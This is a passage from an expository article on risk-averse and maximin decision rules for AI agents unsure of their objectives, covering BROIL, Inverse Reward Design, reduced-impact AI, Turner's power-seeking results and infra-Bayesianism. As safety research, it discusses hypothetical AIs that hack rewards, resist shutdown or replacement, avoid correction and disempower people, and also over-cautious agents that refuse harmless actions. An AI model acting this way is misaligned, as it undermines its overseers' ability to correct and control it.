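where b is positive. As b approaches 0 this becomes the average, and as b grows it approaches the minimum. At b = 0.1, X beats Y by 5.01 to 4.66. At b = 1, Y wins by 4.55 to 1.10. The switch happens at b ≈ 0.14.

The exponential makes low scores dominate. For X at b = 1, the three exponentials are about 0.00005, 0.0003 and 1, so nearly the whole sum comes from u3. A function with low probability has to give a much lower score to matter, because the soft minimum can exceed the score under a function of probability p by up to log(1/p)/b. For X, that limit is log 3, or about 1.10.

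Ranking policies by the soft minimum is the same as ranking them by the average of −exp(−b V), so the rule still averages, but only after a transformation that makes losses count for more than gains. It also depends on the units of the scores, so if we double every score, we have to halve b to get the same choices. Using the soft minimum, which financial mathematicians call entropic risk, in BROIL turns its linear program into another tractable convex problem.

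### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Before BROIL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled from a posterior and then used plain maximin. Their Inverse Reward Design treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose the true reward has feature weights w, and the designer writes a proxy reward. They assumed that the probability of writing it is proportional to

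exp(β w·φ)

where φ lists the average features a robot collects on the training map when it follows the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A proxy is likely if it leads to good behavior on the training map. That map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the posterior over the weight on lava stays wide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested reward hacking as well as the case where the designer forgot about lava. Two sensors identified the terrain correctly during training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive onto the lava, while the worst-case planner went to a target that both sensors recognized.

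In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of familiar terrain. The worst-case planner still avoided lava. Both this planner and the robot that literally followed the written reward did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The worst-case planner had to infer the reward from the labels, a nonlinear transformation of the measurements, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain.

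The planner could take the minimum once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar kinds of terrain. One reward function gives them −5 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and −5. The route totals −4 under both functions, so its whole-route minimum is −4, but taking the minimum at each step gives −10. An agent would take a detour worth −6 only under the per-step rule.

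The per-step rule is more conservative, but it was substantially more reliable in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling explains this. The per-route rule works only if a single sampled function assigns low values to every dangerous terrain, whereas the per-step rule can use a different function for each. If they are right, the per-step rule's advantage came partly from the small number of samples.

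Inverse Reward Design has no way to correct excessive caution and leaves that to follow-up questions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined the method with such questions. The agent works on 12-by-12 grids, collects the maps it encounters into batches, and asks a person which of several reward functions leads to the best behavior on each map. An earlier method that asked about a single map came close to the best behavior after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With ten maps in a batch, one question was enough, though the person had to answer it for each of the ten maps. A program that knew the true reward function stood in for the person, so the test leaves out human mistakes.

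Liampas compared four cautious planners. Two used the lowest reward in each state across 10 or 100 samples, and two used the average reward minus either the variance or 100 times the variance. Subtracting the variance once did best, both at limiting lost reward and at keeping results predictable. The more cautious planners sometimes stayed near the start and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". Caution no longer reduced reward once the agent had asked enough questions to learn the reward function.

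Subtracting variance is a risky substitute for CVaR, however. Suppose an option scores 1 under one function and 5 under another, each with probability 1/2. Its average is 3 and its variance is 4, so its average minus its variance is −1, and it loses to an option that scores 0 under both functions. CVaR and the soft minimum never rank an option below one that scores worse under every function. Liampas describes an extreme case in which an agent with a large variance penalty chooses a harmful action because the agent is certain of its reward.

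### Learning from ambiguous demonstrations

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The test used 2,000 sampled cost functions and calculated CVaR over the worst 1% of cases. The agent that maximized only average reward never replaced parts. The agent that maximized only CVaR sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Policies that balanced the two goals gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst cases.

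The second test used a grid of white and red cells with an exit. In the single demonstration, the demonstrator reached the exit without stepping on red, which left it unclear how bad red cells were and what to do in a corner the demonstrator never visited. BROIL planned for the worst 5% of 2,000 posterior samples. The test compared it with a maximin method by Umar Syed, Michael Bowling and Robert Schapire, and with a risk-neutral method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

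The maximin agent always avoided red cells, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's visits to each kind of cell, which made it wander and delayed its exit. The risk-neutral agent sometimes cut across red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. The BROIL version that measured performance against the demonstrator outperformed both agents on average reward and CVaR.

Some of this advantage came from the test itself, because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had used for planning. The maximin agent also faced an unusually harsh adversary. The original method assumes that designers know which features are good and which are bad, but Brown and colleagues removed that assumption, so the adversary could choose reward functions that contradicted the demonstration. The result is evidence against maximin over every conceivable reward function, but much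 weaker evidence about maximin over a set of plausible ones.

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements with a version called PG-BROIL. The agent runs its current policy, scores the resulting routes under every sampled reward function, and finds the threshold σ. It then adjusts the policy to raise its scores, giving extra weight to the functions at or below the threshold. With λ = 0.8 and q = 5%, the probabilities of those functions are multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8, and the probabilities of the others by 0.8. A bad case can therefore count six times as much as another case of equal probability, even though this setting looks close to averaging.

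In one test, a robot could cross a gray region on the way to its goal. Crossing was worth 50 with probability 40%, 40 with probability 30%, nothing with probability 20%, −40 with probability 5% and −500 with probability 5%. The average is +5, but the average over the worst tenth is −270. Agents with a high λ drove straight through, and agents with a low λ took a long way around. The agent with λ = 0, which was trained entirely on the tail, did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 on both average reward and CVaR because its training became unstable. Replacing CVaR with the soft minimum gave similar results.

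Other tests started from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, the robot had to collect trash and keep out of a gray border. In Reacher, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

| Result per test run | PG-BROIL | Average reward function | Best-fitting reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
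| TrashBot: steps in the gray border | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |
| Reacher: steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |

In TrashBot, caution made the robot more productive. Time in the white area was correlated with good demonstrations but did not make them good. The average reward function gave white cells about as much reward as trash, so the robot could score well under it by idling there. Many of the sampled functions penalized white cells, and the robot could score well under those only by collecting trash.

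In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best of five other methods scored 1.7. PG-BROIL's agent played to avoid being hit, while the average reward function mostly rewarded hitting the opponent. Javed and colleagues reported results at the best value of λ for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), which makes the method look somewhat better than if a designer had to choose λ in advance. The difference at Reacher's target is also small compared with the variation between runs.

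### Soft maximin across several objectives

The soft minimum also applies when an agent has several goals and is certain about all of them. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, presented at a 2021 workshop, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested this idea in four small gridworlds. Each gave the agent one reward for performance and another for avoiding side effects. In one, the agent carried bottles that it might drop and break. In another, it could save time by leaving doors open behind it.

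They were partly concerned with what they call decision paralysis. A maximin agent compares each action with doing nothing. If it has 20 objectives and an action has an independent 10% chance of being harmful under each, the action has an 88% chance of being harmful under at least one, in which case the agent does nothing. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when a soft-minimum rule blocks an action that a simple sum would have chosen and no other plan is available.

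Their most successful rule takes the estimated future reward x of an action under each objective, transforms it, and adds up the results. The transformation is log(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses. Large losses therefore count for far more than large gains, but a larger gain always adds something. An alternative rule uses 1 − exp(−x) for both, so gains above 1 add little. It ranks actions the same way as a soft minimum with b = 1.

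The baseline for these rules was an earlier one that first brings side effects within a fixed threshold and then maximizes performance. All the agents did about equally well after training, so the main differences were in the mistakes they made while learning. In the task with breakable bottles, the mixed log-exponential rule averaged 5.57 during training, against 2.55 for the threshold rule. In the doors task the two were close, at 4.31 and 4.51 respectively.

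The results depended heavily on the units used for each reward. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the performance reward by 100, the purely exponential rule's score with breakable bottles fell from 4.61 to −16.27, while the mixed rule's score stayed at 5.38. But multiplying the side-effect reward by 100 lowered the mixed rule's score to −4.33. No transformation was best in every case, and all of them still needed normalization.

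The journal version, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), reports that the mixed rule learned faster than the threshold rule on three of the four tasks. It also adds a foraging test. When a new resource appeared that never ran out, an agent with the mixed rule collected more of it than an agent with an exponential rule, with very little reduction in its supply of the old one.

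### Uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics together

Recent research has extended these criteria to agents that are also unsure how the world works. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to planning, using posteriors over both rewards and transition probabilities. Its planning update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

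A harder version applies CVaR to the distribution of the total reward, which varies both because the agent doesn't know the true model and because outcomes are random. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) notes that maximizing this CVaR protects against both sources of risk but is intractable. BROIL is easier because it averages over random outcomes first and applies CVaR only to the uncertainty about rewards. An agent can therefore have a good CVaR under BROIL and still take gambles that sometimes end badly, if those gambles are good on average under every likely reward function.

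*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits this second kind of risk. The agent must keep the total cost of a route within a budget with a chosen probability. It knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities, and its policy may depend on more than the current state. Someone has to specify the costs, so the method would not help an agent whose designer forgot about lava. Since 2023, researchers have also used worst-case and averaged scores from groups of reward models to train language models.

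### Bringing back the prior

The main objection to these criteria is that they all need probabilities, and designers turned to maximin because they had no probabilities they trusted. A posterior depends on a prior, and evidence may do little to correct a bad prior. In Inverse Reward Design, the probability that lava is harmful comes entirely from the prior, because the training map has no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward.

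Maximin requires the designer to decide which objectives are admissible, though, and that decision can be harder to justify than a tail fraction. Suppose a designer is sure that u1 and u2 are plausible but thinks u3 is far-fetched. If u3 is included, maximin chooses Y by 4 to 0. If u3 is left out, maximin chooses X by 8 to 5. With CVaR over the worst tenth, the designer can give u3 a probability of 1% and split the rest equally between u1 and u2. X then scores 7.2 and Y scores 4.9. If u3's probability is 0.1% instead, the scores are about 7.9 and 5.0, and Y wins only if the probability exceeds about 4.3%. The designer needs only a rough estimate, because a small error usually has a small effect.

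CVaR also tolerates some error in the probabilities. As its worst-case form implies, a CVaR over the worst tenth is a lower bound on the policy's average value as long as none of the true probabilities is more than ten times the designer's estimate. A designer who distrusts the prior can choose a smaller tail. But CVaR offers no protection against a reward function that the posterior gives zero probability, because ten times zero is still zero.

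Nguyen and colleagues consider a designer who knows the means and covariances of the rewards but not the shape of their distribution. The Gaussian formula still applies, but with z replaced by √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3 for ε = 10% instead of 1.28. In the earlier example with two uncertain actions, this weaker assumption lowers the guarantee from a coin flip from 5.5 to −0.6.

Ruan and colleagues allow for every distribution within a chosen distance θ of a reference distribution, where distance measures how far probability has to move between reward functions. Unlike CVaR, this can give weight to reward functions that the reference distribution excludes. For average reward, the worst case is the usual average minus θ times a norm of the occupancy measure. With the Euclidean norm, this term penalizes the agent for relying heavily on a few state-action pairs, whose rewards might be wrong. For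 the percentile criterion, they show that if the reference distribution belongs to a family that includes the Gaussian, planning for all these distributions is equivalent to using the reference distribution with a stricter ε. The designer still has to choose θ, which again means deciding where to draw the boundary of a set.

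## From 2015: worst-case objectives as a limit on what an AI may change

A worst-case target can also be used more modestly, to stop an AI from making things worse while its designers are unsure what they want. A 2015 proposal combines maximin with a particular zero point to create a reduced-impact AI, one that changes little in the world beyond its task.

### The status quo as zero

For each candidate utility function, the designer works out the expected value of the world if the AI shuts down immediately, and subtracts it from the function. The status quo then has a value of 0 under every candidate. The AI follows maximin:

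maximize over π: min over v of E[v | O, π]

where O is the information the designers have given the AI about the world. Shutting down always scores 0, so the AI never chooses a policy with a negative minimum. It acts only if no candidate loses in expectation.

Suppose the status quo scores 6, 4 and 1 under the three functions in the running example. Measured from there, options X and Y look like this:

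| | u1 | u2 | u3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| X with probability 4/9, otherwise Y | 1.22 | 2.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

An AI that can't randomize shuts down. If it can randomize, it will choose the lottery in the last row. The guarantee covers only expected values, and one function ends up below 0 whichever option comes up.

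Fixing the zero solves half of the normalization problem. Multiplying a function by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss, so the units don't affect whether the AI may act, though they still affect which permitted action it prefers.

The information in O matters because an AI that has too little of it may accept a loss in one world for a gain in another. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to two worlds. A plan would add 10 to u1 and take 8 from u2 in the first world, and take 8 from u1 and add 10 to u2 in the second. Both functions gain 1 on average, so the AI goes ahead, and one of them loses 8 in the actual world. To prevent this, designers would have to give the AI everything they know, and nobody can write all of that down.

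The value of the status quo is also hard to calculate because it depends on what people will do later, including whether they build a better AI. An AI that overestimates this value refuses harmless actions, and one that underestimates it permits harmful ones.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines for measuring an agent's side effects: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the state that would result if it did nothing from its previous step onward. A poorly chosen baseline can lead an agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause, or to undo its own good work so that the world ends up as it would have been anyway. The maximin design gives the agent less reason to undo good work, because it counts only losses under some candidate objective, whereas a penalty on distance from the baseline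 also counts improvements.

Another difficulty is that the result of inaction may itself be bad, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out. If a dam is about to burst, an AI that lets it burst scores 0, and the AI will stay idle if even one candidate objective scores the repair below 0. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment, so an idle AI is not quite the same baseline as no AI. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the expected value of the world without the agent as the threshold between benefit and harm.

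### Learning from a signal

Maximin can use evidence about which function is right without assigning probabilities to the functions. Suppose there are two candidates, v1 and v2. One outcome is worth 5 under v1 and 0 under v2, a second is worth 0 under v1 and 5 under v2, and a third is a compromise worth 3 under both. Before choosing, the AI sees a signal that points to the correct function 75% of the time.

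Without the signal, maximin selects the compromise. Following the signal is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whether v1 or v2 is right, so maximin prefers it to the compromise. The same holds for any signal that is right more than 60% of the time. The designer has to specify how likely each signal is if v1 is right, but not how likely v1 is to be right. Wald's statistician treated an unknown parameter the same way.

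The AI has to adopt this policy before it sees the signal. If it compared the outcomes after seeing the signal, the first two would each have a minimum of 0 and it would choose the compromise. Learning about the functions conflicts with the need for a detailed O. Once O describes the world closely enough, the AI makes the same predictions about future observations whichever function is right, so it can't learn about the functions from them. The proposal offers no way to restore learning without weakening the guarantee.

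### Adding a task

To give the AI a job, the designer adds a task objective u with a small weight ε:

maximize over π: ε E[u | O, π] + min over v of E[v | O, π]

The weight ε limits the damage the AI will do. Because the AI can always shut down instead, it won't lower any candidate objective by more than ε times what it gains on the task. If ε is 0.01 and the AI can gain at most 200 on the task, no candidate falls by more than 2 in expectation.

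An AI with this design may not stop when people press a shutdown button. If people are less likely to press it when u is the right objective, a press is evidence against u, and the AI has reason to pursue u less vigorously afterwards. But suppose it has drained part of a lake for its task, which lowered its score on one candidate objective to −2. After the press, it can raise its minimum score by refilling the lake, so it begins a second large project when people want it to do nothing. The proposal bounds the expected harm from this, but designers may not trust the AI's own calculation of the bound.

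In *Be Considerate* (2021), an agent that finishes its task receives a bonus equal to the lowest value that any of several possible value functions gives to the final state. This encourages the agent to help others as well as to avoid harming them. The status-quo design is more cautious, though it will also help when the result is better under every candidate objective.

### Mistaken and demanding members

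Suppose one objective in the set is a mistake. People may eventually notice and build a new AI without it. Critics of the proposal worried that the first AI would foresee this and try to prevent the replacement or get the mistaken objective included in the new AI. The reply was that the status quo already includes people building the new AI. Blocking them would be a loss under the new AI's objective, so the first AI won't do it if that objective is in its set. The reply fails if people discover a value that no objective in the set represents.

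The other worry was that one function could take up most of the AI's effort. A common zero prevents the simplest version, in which someone shifts one function far below the others, but one function may still be harder to satisfy. Say the AI has 12 units of effort, and each unit raises v1 or v2 by 1 but raises v3 by only 0.1. Under maximin, the AI puts 10 units into v3 and 1 into each of the others, leaving all three at 1. An equal split would have produced 4, 4 and 0.4.

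A soft minimum would reduce this effect, as would a target that starts close to a sum and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow. Another suggestion was to maximize the sum of the functions' logarithms. In this example, that rule divides the effort equally whatever the units, because multiplying v3 by 10 only adds a constant to its logarithm. The rule therefore needs no normalization beyond setting the status quo to zero, but it applies only where every function is already above 0.

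### A function and its negative

Adding functions to the set leaves fewer actions that lower the value of none of them. In the extreme case, the set contains both a function v and its negative, −v. Any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so the AI can do only what leaves v's expected value unchanged. With enough such pairs, inaction is the only option left. A set built from many people's wishes could contain a pair by accident, and someone who wanted to stop the AI could add one on purpose.

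Switching to minimax regret doesn't avoid the problem, as Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved in a result called "no free lunch for robust optimization". Turner measures a policy by its proportional regret:

(best achievable value − value of the policy) / (best achievable value − worst achievable value)

Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and it doesn't change when we add a constant to a reward function or multiply the function by a positive number. Negating a reward function swaps its best and worst policies, so a policy with a regret of 0.3 under R has a regret of 0.7 under −R. The two regrets always add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2.

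In Turner's example, an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. One reward function gives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The other does the reverse, so it is the first function negated and shifted by 1. An agent that cares equally about all times can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under each function.

The result applies even if nobody deliberately lists opposite functions. If a designer knows only that the reward for each state is between 4 and 5, and allows every combination, the set contains a reversed copy of each function, with 9 − r in place of each reward r. Any policy then has a proportional regret of at least 1/2 under some function. But half of the attainable difference may be small here, because the rewards for any two states differ by at most 1.

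The theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing about the true function. With a signal that is right 75% of the time, the agent in the two-state example could stay in the indicated state and lose only a quarter of the attainable value on average. Turner considers a stronger form of help, in which a supervisor switches the agent to the best policy for the true function after t steps. If the agent can always get back to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret is at most

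1 − γ^(t+k)

With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the bound is about 14%. With γ = 0.9 it is 79%, because the early mistakes make up much more of the total. An irreversible choice can make a later correction useless. Turner also calls it optimistic to assume that the supervisor can change the policy at will, since an agent may act to avoid correction.

### Choosing the set

A good admissible set is small but contains the true function. An expert can list the candidates, which keeps the set small and lets people discuss each one. But experts leave things out, as Alice did with lava.

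Designers can instead keep every function consistent with what people do. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) gives the example of a store that considers every model of customer choice that fits its past sales. The paper adds an expert's belief that the best achievable result is unlikely to be large, and looks for a policy that does well across all these models and even better if the expert is right.

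Observed choices alone rule out too few reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that the rewards consistent with demonstrations include degenerate ones, such as a constant reward that makes all behavior equally good. If a reduced-impact AI's set of candidate functions included one constant function, that function would score 0 whatever the AI did, so the minimum could never rise above 0 and the AI would have no reason to prefer a large improvement to doing nothing. The paper adds constraints to shrink the set, and selects the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be much worse. If designers required some minimum gap from every function in the set, they would exclude constant functions and functions that rank the baseline above the demonstrators.

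Designers can also keep opposite objectives out of the candidate set by specifying which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire specified for their driving agent that collisions were bad and speed was good, so no candidate could reward collisions. This works only if the list of features is complete. Later researchers have also defined the candidate set by how well each reward correlates with a proxy.

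*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an estimated utility function and includes every function within a chosen distance of it. Suppose each function is a weighted sum of features, ŵ is the estimated list of weights, and Δ is the change in the features compared with the status quo. With ordinary Euclidean distance and a radius ρ, the worst-case gain is

ŵ·Δ − ρ|Δ|

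If ŵ has length 1 and ρ is 0.5, the AI can act only when Δ points within 60 degrees of ŵ. Once ρ reaches 1, no change has a positive worst-case gain, because the ball includes a function under which every change has zero gain. If ρ is larger than 1, the ball also contains some functions together with their negatives.

Designers may also leave out functions that the evidence allows but nobody finds plausible, much as Gajdos and colleagues used a smaller set of probabilities. Marklund and colleagues write that the central concern about misaligned AI is that it will pursue something unrelated to what people want and cause a catastrophe as a byproduct, not that it will pursue the opposite of what they want. They therefore compare the world without the agent to a trajectory unrelated to human preferences, such as a *Minecraft* world made of random blocks, whose value they call the orthogonal value.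 In an example on a 48-by-48 grid, the orthogonal value is 0, and the world without the agent is worth about 7.8 because past and future human activity improves that world.

This suggests that a designer could discard every function that ranks a scrambled world above the one people have built, as −v normally does. The test isn't neutral, because it would also exclude the views of someone who sincerely thinks the present world contains more suffering than it is worth. The gap between the two reference values could also provide a common unit for the functions that pass. Marklund and colleagues already use it to measure the degree of a catastrophe. In their grid example, an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has gone halfway across that gap.

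A third way to remove implausible members is to estimate their probabilities. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tried this with a language model that tutors students in mathematics. The right teaching strategy was uncertain, so a classifier produced a set of plausible strategies, calibrated to include the right one 95% of the time. The model wrote 32 replies, and a second model scored each one under every strategy. Picking a reply at random gave a reward of 0.858. Choosing the reply with the highest weighted average score raised the reward to 0.892, while choosing the one with the highest minimum score lowered it to 0.809.

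The sets were wide, containing 77% of the strategies on average. More than half the time they included generic answers and telling the student the solution. Scores were lowest under those strategies, so the worst-case rule concentrated on them, much as maximin put most of the effort into v3. Better predictions might have removed those strategies from the sets, since the classifier identified the recorded strategy only 47% of the time. When language models reviewed scientific papers, the worst-case rule made the reviews more actionable in five of six comparisons with random sampling, but averaging did better in all six.

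### When the true objective is missing

Some functions can be left out of the set without harm. If the AI gets no feedback about its objective, for example, the set doesn't need to include averages of its members. If some member is always within 2 of the true function, the guarantee falls by at most 2. Omissions are dangerous when they leave a concern out of every member. If no candidate includes the lake, the AI may drain it for a trivial gain.

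*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) plans for this possibility. If the truth lies outside the set with probability at most α, the worst-case expected value of an action is

(1 − α) × (lowest value in the set) + α × (lowest value anywhere)

Suppose α is 5%. An action worth at least 5 inside the set but possibly −200 outside it scores −5.25, and one worth at least 3 inside and −10 outside scores 2.35. The second action scores higher, although ordinary maximin would choose the first. The designer still needs some idea of how bad outcomes could be outside the set.

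Objectives unrelated to the true one may also offer some protection. Turner's method of attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue auxiliary goals. In small gridworlds, it led to cautious but effective behavior even when the goals were random. Breaking expensive equipment, for instance, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. These results support a worst-case target only indirectly, because the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve, not on how its actions score under the worst candidate objective.

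### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent's hypotheses about its environment can also leave out the truth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, to deal with this problem. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that no agent can hold a perfect model of a world that includes itself. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses must all be simple enough for it to compute, so it is in effect wrongly certain that the world is that simple.

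An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. If the world is an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with no restriction on the others. The agent uses maximin within each hypothesis C_i and averages across them with prior weights w_i:

V(π) = Σ_i w_i · min over P in C_i of E_P[u | π]

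The utility function is fixed here and the environment varies, so this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with an added prior. If the world fits one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it without modeling everything else.

The theory also changes how agents update. The covered coin has a claim on one side and its negation on the other. The bet wins 3 if the true one is showing and loses 2 otherwise. Let q be the unknown probability that the claim is true. If the agent plans to bet whichever side it sees, the cases where the claim is showing contribute (5q − 2)/2 to the plan's expected value, and the other cases contribute (3 − 5q)/2. The total is 0.5 for every q.

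Once a Gamma-maximin agent sees the claim, it drops the second term. The first could be as low as −1, so it declines the bet. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the second term as a record of what it would have gained had it seen the negation. Betting still totals 0.5, while declining leaves only (3 − 5q)/2, which could be −1. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore bets as planned and has no reason to avoid looking.

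*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit of caution with another bet. A powerful predictor, Omega, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob gains 1.1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may decline. He thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so he bets. But Omega can choose a question he will get wrong unless he is right about both, which has only a 1/4 chance. His expected result is then 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question. Any bet could then lose on average, while refusing is worth 0 under every distribution, so the agent refuses. Bob could protect himself too, but only by allowing Omega's choice to depend on his answers, which his model rules out.

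*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof of concept for an agent of this kind. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with unknown probabilities. The problems had only one state and finitely many outcomes, so it remains unclear how well the method scales. Theory about how fast such agents learn is further along. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers hypotheses that recommend one action in each state and leave the results of all other actions open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares a learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier standard than the best choice in hindsight.

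### Remote disasters and wide sets

Critics of infra-Bayesianism ask why a remote disaster wouldn't dominate every decision. Suppose a meteor might strike today:

| | Ordinary day | Meteor strike |
|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 10 | −100 |
| Say goodbye to family | 1 | −99 |

If both columns belong to one hypothesis, maximin counts only the second, and the agent spends every day saying goodbye. Defenders of the theory accept this but reply that the agent should treat the columns as separate hypotheses with prior weights. With weights of 95% and 5%, going to work scores 4.5 and saying goodbye scores −4. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does adds the same amount to every action's score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

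Some critics think sets of intermediate width cause the trouble. If anything could follow from any action, every action looks equally bad and the set gives no guidance. If the set is somewhat narrower, the agent may use its resources to fight an imaginary opponent. For example, an agent that understands all of physics except one particle might treat data from an experiment on that particle as a hostile program and destroy the laboratory. Defenders again point to the prior, which can also give weight to hypotheses in which the particle behaves normally. They keep the worst case inside each hypothesis because it guarantees that, if the true environment fits a hypothesis the agent can learn, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the worst-case value for that hypothesis.

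This answer works by bringing back probabilities, and someone has to justify the weights. Designers could treat candidate objectives in the same way. Suppose an action is worth 10 under v. A single set containing v and −v blocks it, because it is worth −10 under −v. If the designer gives 95% of the weight to a set with v alone and 5% to the set with both, the action scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and the AI goes ahead. This makes the AI useful again but removes the guarantee that its actions won't make things worse under −v.

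### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single utility function. The argument starts from the ethics of population size. Making a small population of very happy people slightly happier, while adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, seems no worse. Then giving everyone in the larger population the same welfare, still low but somewhat higher than the worst-off had, seems no worse either. Yet most people think the original population was better than this last one. These plausible judgments form a circle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all of them.

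Eckersley considers two ways to build uncertainty into the objective. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings. In a circle of n + 1 steps, every ranking violates at least one step, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/(n + 1). With four steps, the system must violate some principle with at least 25% probability.

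These theorems also apply to maximin, because it ranks every pair of options. Eckersley makes the same objection to the soft minimum and adds that it needs an exchange rate between the objectives. A partial order that prefers one option only when every candidate function agrees would avoid both problems, but the agent would then need another way to choose between unranked options. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equal, or looking for a clearly better one, and concedes that none of these is ideal. The reduced-impact AI already does nothing when its functions disagree about whether to act. A system with probabilities could also take the option most likely to be best if its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision.

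Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. That exception may be very broad. Turner proved that, in many environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, so people who can switch an AI off threaten most of the objectives it might have. Setting the status quo as zero gives firmer protection. If at least one candidate function assigns value to people's control over their future, disempowering them counts as a loss, however high it scores on the other functions.

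## From 2020: worst-case choice between ethical theories

The candidate objectives can also be whole ethical theories. Someone who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong still has to decide what to eat, and philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty. Most of the literature is recent, but Catholic theologians were already arguing about a worst-case rule in the seventeenth century. The most systematic defense of averaging, *Moral Uncertainty* by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, appeared in 2020.

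### The safer opinion

Moral theology became a field of bitter conflict within the early modern Church, according to *Writing the History of Moral Theology* (2015). Theologians disagreed about what people may do when they doubt whether a moral law forbids an action. Obeying the doubtful law is the safer course, because giving up a permitted action is not a sin.

In 1577 the Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina proposed a lenient answer, probabilism. As the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* defines it, a person may follow a solidly probable opinion in favor of liberty even if the opposite opinion is more probable. ("Probable" meant that many prudent people could accept the opinion.)

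Tutiorism, from the Latin for "safer", was the opposing view. Catholic Answers treats it as another name for rigorism, which required people to follow the safer opinion unless they were practically certain that the action was lawful. Pope Alexander VIII condemned this strict form in 1690. In 1679, Innocent XI had condemned the opposite extreme, laxism, which let people act on even a slightly probable opinion.

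A milder form permitted the less safe course if the opinion in its favor was "most probable". The encyclopedia article *Tutiorism* notes that the Church never formally condemned this version, though theologians now reject it. They object that God would have placed an intolerable burden on people by requiring it. Strict tutiorism is close to maximin with only two values, safe and possibly sinful. The likelihood of sin makes no difference unless it is practically zero.

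### Three rules for moral uncertainty

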